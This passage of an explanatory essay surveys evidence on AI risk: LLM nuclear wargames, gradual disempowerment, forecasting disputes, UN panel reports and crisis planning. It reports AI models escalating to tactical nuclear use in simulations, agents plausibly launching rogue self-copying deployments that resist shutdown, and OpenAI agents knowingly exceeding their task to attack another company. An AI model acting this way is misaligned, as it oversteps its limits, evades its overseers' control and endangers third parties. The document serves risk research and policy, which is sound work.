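In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

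At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, twice because of a simulated accident and once because Gemini chose it. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

These rates depend heavily on the scenario, so a single escalation score for a model would be misleading. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. Its overall rate of 64% therefore depends partly on how many games of each kind Payne ran. Payne notes that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase.

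The larger problem is that the models in these games made the decisions, whereas a real government might use AI to summarise intelligence, suggest options or advise a leader. Different properties of the model matter for each use. An AI that summarises intelligence could mislead leaders by underestimating an opponent, as GPT-5.2 tended to do in the open-ended games, even if it never recommended an attack.

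If AI only advises, the risk also depends on how often people follow the advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model recommends a nuclear strike in one crisis out of ten. If leaders follow that advice one time in 100, it leads to a strike in one crisis out of 1,000. If they have only minutes to decide and follow it one time in five, it leads to a strike in one crisis out of 50. The risk could therefore rise 20-fold without any change in the model.

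Payne published the simulation's code and results, so researchers could run the same games on each new model and build up a record of how models tend to behave. So far there has been only one tournament, and a useful series would also have people play the same games for comparison. Governments would have to supply the other half of the record, which is what tasks in nuclear command they give to AI and how often officers in exercises follow advice that the organisers have deliberately made wrong. Governments may well measure this, but they are unlikely to publish the results in detail.

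### Gradual disempowerment

Nobody has to plan a coup or start a war for people to lose control of their future. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that keeps economies, governments and cultures running. Kulveit and colleagues argue for it in roughly these steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
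2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles. Organisations that refuse to use it lose to competitors that do.
4. As the systems need people less, people have less power to influence them.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.
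6. Eventually people can't direct resources or change what happens, and may struggle even to meet their basic needs.

The argument relies on a comparison with *rentier states*, whose governments have less need to listen to the public because they are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, perhaps because it already had strong institutions when it found oil. Today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI replaced most workers, so the risk depends largely on whether those institutions could survive without the bargaining power that workers and taxpayers have now.

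Governments could also tax AI companies and share the money, which would protect people's incomes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people dependent on the state when the state needs them least. This is a good argument against the idea that redistribution alone solves the problem, but it doesn't show that people would lose the vote or that governments would stop paying.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people also react to what they expect. A rumour, for example, can cause a run on a healthy bank. Workers, voters and politicians may therefore resist AI long before it replaces them.

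Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect competition to punish countries and companies that hold back. But they don't estimate how strong the opposition would be, so Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the slide is the default outcome. The objection is less reassuring about the future in general, because Jedlička expects the resistance could involve major social conflict.

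Slow adoption is another reason for doubt, because it gives people more time to notice the handover and respond. But it doesn't prevent the final outcome if each step is hard to reverse.

### Measuring adoption instead of ability

A capability test can show which jobs AI could take over, but people lose influence only when organisations hand those jobs over. Measures of adoption are therefore better evidence about gradual disempowerment than test scores. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture and politics, they suggest tracking the share of popular content that AI creates and AI's role in courts and policymaking.

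National statistics offices already track the share of a country's income that goes to workers. In the United States, it stayed near 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A sustained fall would fit their scenario, but trade, market power and other technologies can also lower the share. Since 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use AI. This is useful for measuring how widely AI has spread, but a company that uses AI to polish emails counts the same as one that lets AI choose suppliers.

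The AI Security Institute has come closer to measuring delegation by classifying more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services according to how much an agent could do without a person. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents take actions such as transferring assets instead of only reading data. The series is short, and it does not measure how often people use the tools or how much money agents move.

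Researchers can also look for signs that individuals are handing over their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the AI might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

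In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases higher than average, so a company that trains its models to please users might make the problem worse. Anthropic could repeat the analysis every year, but one company's chat records can't show how much influence people have over an economy or a state.

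A record of delegated decisions should weight them by importance, because a simple count can miss most of an increase in delegation. Suppose a company lets AI approve any purchase below $1,000. That might cover 80% of its purchases but only 5% of its spending. If the company raises the limit to $50,000, the share of purchases might rise only to 99%, while the share of spending rises from 5% to 60%.

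Formal human approval can hide delegation too. A manager who approves 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If the manager rejects almost none, the AI may be very reliable, or the manager may have stopped checking. The company can test whether the manager is checking by inserting some clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the manager catches.

Analysts also need a different formula to extend these series, because a share can't keep doubling past 100%. A common choice is an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows exponentially. If 10% of decisions are delegated and that ratio doubles every year, the share rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64% over the next four years. Doubling the share itself would give 160% by the fourth year. Real adoption may also level off well below 100%, and the level is hard to predict from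 early data.

Even an accurate forecast of adoption would leave open how much delegation is too much. That depends partly on whether people could take the work back, and service outages offer some evidence. The AI Security Institute found that during one outage of the companion service Character.AI, posts in an online community of its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate. Many described anxiety or other symptoms of withdrawal. Banks, ministries and hospitals could plan their own outages by switching off their AI systems for a day each year and recording which services their staff could still provide.

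## Using a shared record when people disagree about the risk

Better records would help with every scenario discussed so far, but they can settle an argument only if people who disagree come closer to agreeing when they see the same evidence. Studies of forecasters suggest that this happens less than one might hope.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project took place in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the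 effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Risk by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
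| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the five-point fall was only partly due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A record of AI capabilities is direct evidence about only the first of these.

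The two groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

Participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that they could answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many other AI abilities, which is often debated in public, was not a strong crux.

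The study was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed. It also took place before most of the evidence in the worked cases existed. Its definition of catastrophe covers extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, but not a future in which people survive without any power. Commenting on the study, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that extinction might be five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, so a different definition could have produced different numbers.

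### Does being right about AI progress make someone right about the risk?

If people can't agree, we could trust whoever has forecast best so far. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea with a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had answers by 2025.

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025, the probabilities were 8.6% and 2.3%, respectively.

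But specialists were further off than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists had expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

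Forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore don't support the claim that the people who saw this coming are more worried, or the claim that they are less worried. Few of the questions were about AI, so the tournament could have missed a link between accuracy on AI and views on AI risk. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

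Forecasters do respond to new evidence. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reports that over nine months both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. Superforecasters started with lower estimates and raised them about twice as much as experts did. Most forecasters changed their estimates little, though, and a larger impact isn't necessarily more dangerous.

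The same survey, taken in April and May, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, and the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Without that assumption, the experts' chance for 2039 is roughly 20%. By November, the *AI 2027* forecasters were giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Both groups follow METR's time horizons, so they disagree about what the horizons imply.

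The survey's forecasts of those horizons soon looked too low. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. If recent models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and their 80% horizon is a quarter of that, the 80% horizon is now about 10 hours, while the median expert had expected eight hours by 2030. This is a good reason to discount the panel's short-term forecasts, but given the tournament's results, it would be rash to discount its longer-term forecasts as much.

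### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

Forecasters are unusual people, so a much larger survey helps. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives more detail on the method.

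The two groups had similar views of which tasks AI can already do as well as a skilled professional. They had very different views of what comes next:

- 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.
- 5% of American workers and over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

Yet people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and this link was similar whether or not they worked at Anthropic. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in what they expect from AI rather than in how they think the labour market works.

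This is almost the reverse of the pattern in the forecasters' debate. If people mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve, new measurements should bring their views closer together as 2030 approaches. Measurements of capability will help much less if people agree that AI will become very capable but disagree about whether it would then kill anyone. Anthropic's questions were about work and the economy, so we can't tell from the answers which kind of disagreement the public has about catastrophe.

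Staff may also know something that the public doesn't. They use AI every day, and 59% of them said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and staff profit if it happens. The public's figures leave out the 12% to 21% of people, depending on the question, who answered "don't know".

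### Two official records

Governments have tried to give everyone the same evidence to start from. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, summarises research on general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but over 100 independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write the report and decide what goes in. It leaves out policy recommendations and any overall probability of catastrophe, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree to use the same document.

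The United Nations now has a body of its own. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. The panel has published two things:

- **A preliminary report in July 2026**, covering seven fields from AI science to human rights. The panel's page for its *Preliminary Report* gives the central warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities.
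- **A brief in September 2026** on the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, lists a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

The panel covers only non-military uses, so it can't supply the missing records on autonomous weapons and nuclear command. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so agreement between it and the *International AI Safety Report* is not fully independent.

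Both records go out of date quickly. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) cites the July report as finding that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is already below that range. The panel's next annual report is for a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow almost sevenfold in that time. Short briefs on single events are a sensible way to fill the gap.

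Even a neutral summary involves choices that people can dispute. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the July report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. This matters for the September brief, because the break-in it describes can seem to be about agents with goals of their own or about a company that left off its safeguards, depending on where one starts. The panel includes both, calling overlooked security practices the immediate lesson and agents' goals the graver concern. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

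### One record, two readings

At the end of 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compared the case for existential risk with the evidence since 2023. It found that nobody had observed any of three things the case requires: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with strategic awareness of its own, or lethal misalignment that people can't correct. It concluded that talk of extinction mainly distracts from surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies.

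Less than a year later, people inside the industry interpreted the record very differently. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest, and a television interviewer asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether AI could kill all humans. According to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, a hostile account, Amodei avoided the question and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, described AI that September as underwhelming in daily use but "terrifying in its trajectory". El Louadi judges AI by what it has done so far, while the people giving warnings look at where it seems to be going.

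| Claim | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| El Louadi: progress has not accelerated | Wrong on three of Epoch AI's four measures. The change came with reasoning models, before the paper appeared. |
| El Louadi: AI does not keep improving itself | Still true of AI working alone. But METR thinks AI caused most of a roughly doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. |
| El Louadi: no lethal misalignment that people can't correct | Still true. OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their task to attack another company, but OpenAI shut them down and nobody was hurt. |
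| Warnings: AI's abilities are growing dangerously fast | Well supported for hacking and programming, much less so for laboratory biology. |
| Warnings: AI could kill everyone | No result from 2026 tests this directly. |

Two of El Louadi's graphs were weak evidence even in 2025. One plots the progress that a fixed formula predicts from growth in training computation, so it would have looked smooth whatever the models could do. The other shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. The gains could have shrunk because scores were nearing the test's maximum, rather than because of diminishing returns.

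El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. How much more depends on when they would have expected to see signs of one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and assume for simplicity that signs appear only if it is. If a real danger had a 90% chance of producing signs by 2025, seeing none should lower the estimate to about 2%. If that chance was only 10%, the estimate should fall to about 18%. Most worried people expect the signs to come late, so the lack of signs so far barely affects their view. This is logically sound, but they should then say which signs they expect and when.

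The warnings have the opposite weakness. A warning without a date or a specific result can never turn out to be wrong, and outsiders can't check evidence that companies keep private. But insiders may have seen evidence that nobody else has. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their best internal models can be released safely. The UN panel and METR have confirmed parts of this account from outside.

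### A procedure for a discussion

People who disagree can make their argument testable by writing down a few things before the next results arrive. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack causing $100 billion in damage by 2032 at 20%, and Ben puts it at 1%.

1. **Agree on the series.** They choose the AI Security Institute's practice networks. They also settle how to count cheating, and what to do if the institute changes the test or stops publishing.
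2. **Name a result that would change their minds.** They pick a model breaking into a network in at least half its attempts while a professional security team defends it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a more systematic way to find such questions, in which experts build simplified Bayesian networks out of them.
3. **Set a date and choose a judge.** They choose the end of 2027 and a colleague whom both trust.
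4. **Write down the estimates.** Each of them gives the probability of the result, and the risk of the attack with and without it.
5. **Attach an action.** They state what they would support if the result came in.
6. **Score the forecasts** when the date arrives.

The judge matters because results rarely give a clear answer to the question. METR reported in 2026 that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not keep it running if the company tried hard to stop it. Given that finding, two people who had bet on whether AI could "copy itself and avoid shutdown" might both claim to have won.

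Here are Ana's and Ben's invented estimates:

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the result by the end of 2027 | 80% | 30% | |
| Risk of the attack now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Risk if the result happens | 22% | 2.4% | 19.6 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 12% | 0.4% | 11.6 points |

They can check that their numbers are consistent. For Ana, 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 12% = 20%, which matches her current estimate. If it didn't match, she would already expect to revise her estimate in a particular direction and should do so now.

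The table also shows why few cruxes close the gap between two people's estimates. If the result happens, Ben's estimate more than doubles, but Ana's rises too, and they end up slightly further apart. They would move much closer only if the model failed. People looking for common ground should therefore ask what would reassure the worried side as well as what would alarm the sceptic.

They can score each forecast by its squared error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the result happens, Ana scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.09. One question proves little, so they need a dozen or more. Even then, the winner's score is a reason to trust them mainly on tests of hacking, because the institute found no link in its tournament between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk.

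It is often easier to agree on an action than on a probability. If a programme would halve the chance of the attack, it prevents $10 billion of expected damage by Ana's estimate and $0.5 billion by Ben's. Both should support it if it costs $300 million, and neither should if it costs $20 billion. They need to settle their disagreement only if it costs between $0.5 billion and $10 billion. One sceptic in the 2023 debate went further and argued that governments should act the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

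### From scenarios to government plans

Governments face the same problem because they usually rank risks by likelihood and harm before preparing for them. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that such rankings work badly when experts' estimates differ so much. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people can spread before they have symptoms.

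Britain's national assessment also excludes risks with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000 and risks more than two years away. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% is about 1.6 in 100,000 a year. So even the sceptics' estimate is above the minimum likelihood, although the two-year limit could still exclude the risk.

Mengesha and colleagues propose asking what a government would have to be able to *do* in many different crises. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers today, for example, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it order a shutdown? Their method has three stages:

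1. **Collect varied scenarios.** They use four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. This keeps one popular fear from dominating. In an older American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism.
2. **Rate each government ability against each scenario.** Raters ask whether it applies, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then score how well it works and what side effects it has.
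3. **Choose a rule for setting priorities.** A government might want abilities that help in most scenarios, or only those that would stop the worst ones.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 abilities, and most rules produced nearly the same ranking. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. The exception, a rule that counted only abilities able to change the course of a crisis, favoured containing AI systems already in use. If the similarity between rankings holds up, Ana and Ben could agree on what a government should prepare first without agreeing on the risk.

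Loss of control looked like the hardest risk to prepare for one ability at a time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise in biological and cyber crises.

These results are only illustrative, because the team did the rating itself and no more than two people rated each ability. The full version would need several experts to rate each of 1,820 pairings of ability and scenario. It also assumes a generally competent government instead of checking what a particular one can do.

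The method doesn't specify when a government should start paying for expensive preparations, but a capability record could be used to decide that. For example, a government could commit now to fund a team for shutting down rented computers as soon as METR finds that agents could keep a rogue deployment running. Ministers who disagree about how likely that finding is could still agree on the commitment, because the government would spend the money only if METR made the finding.
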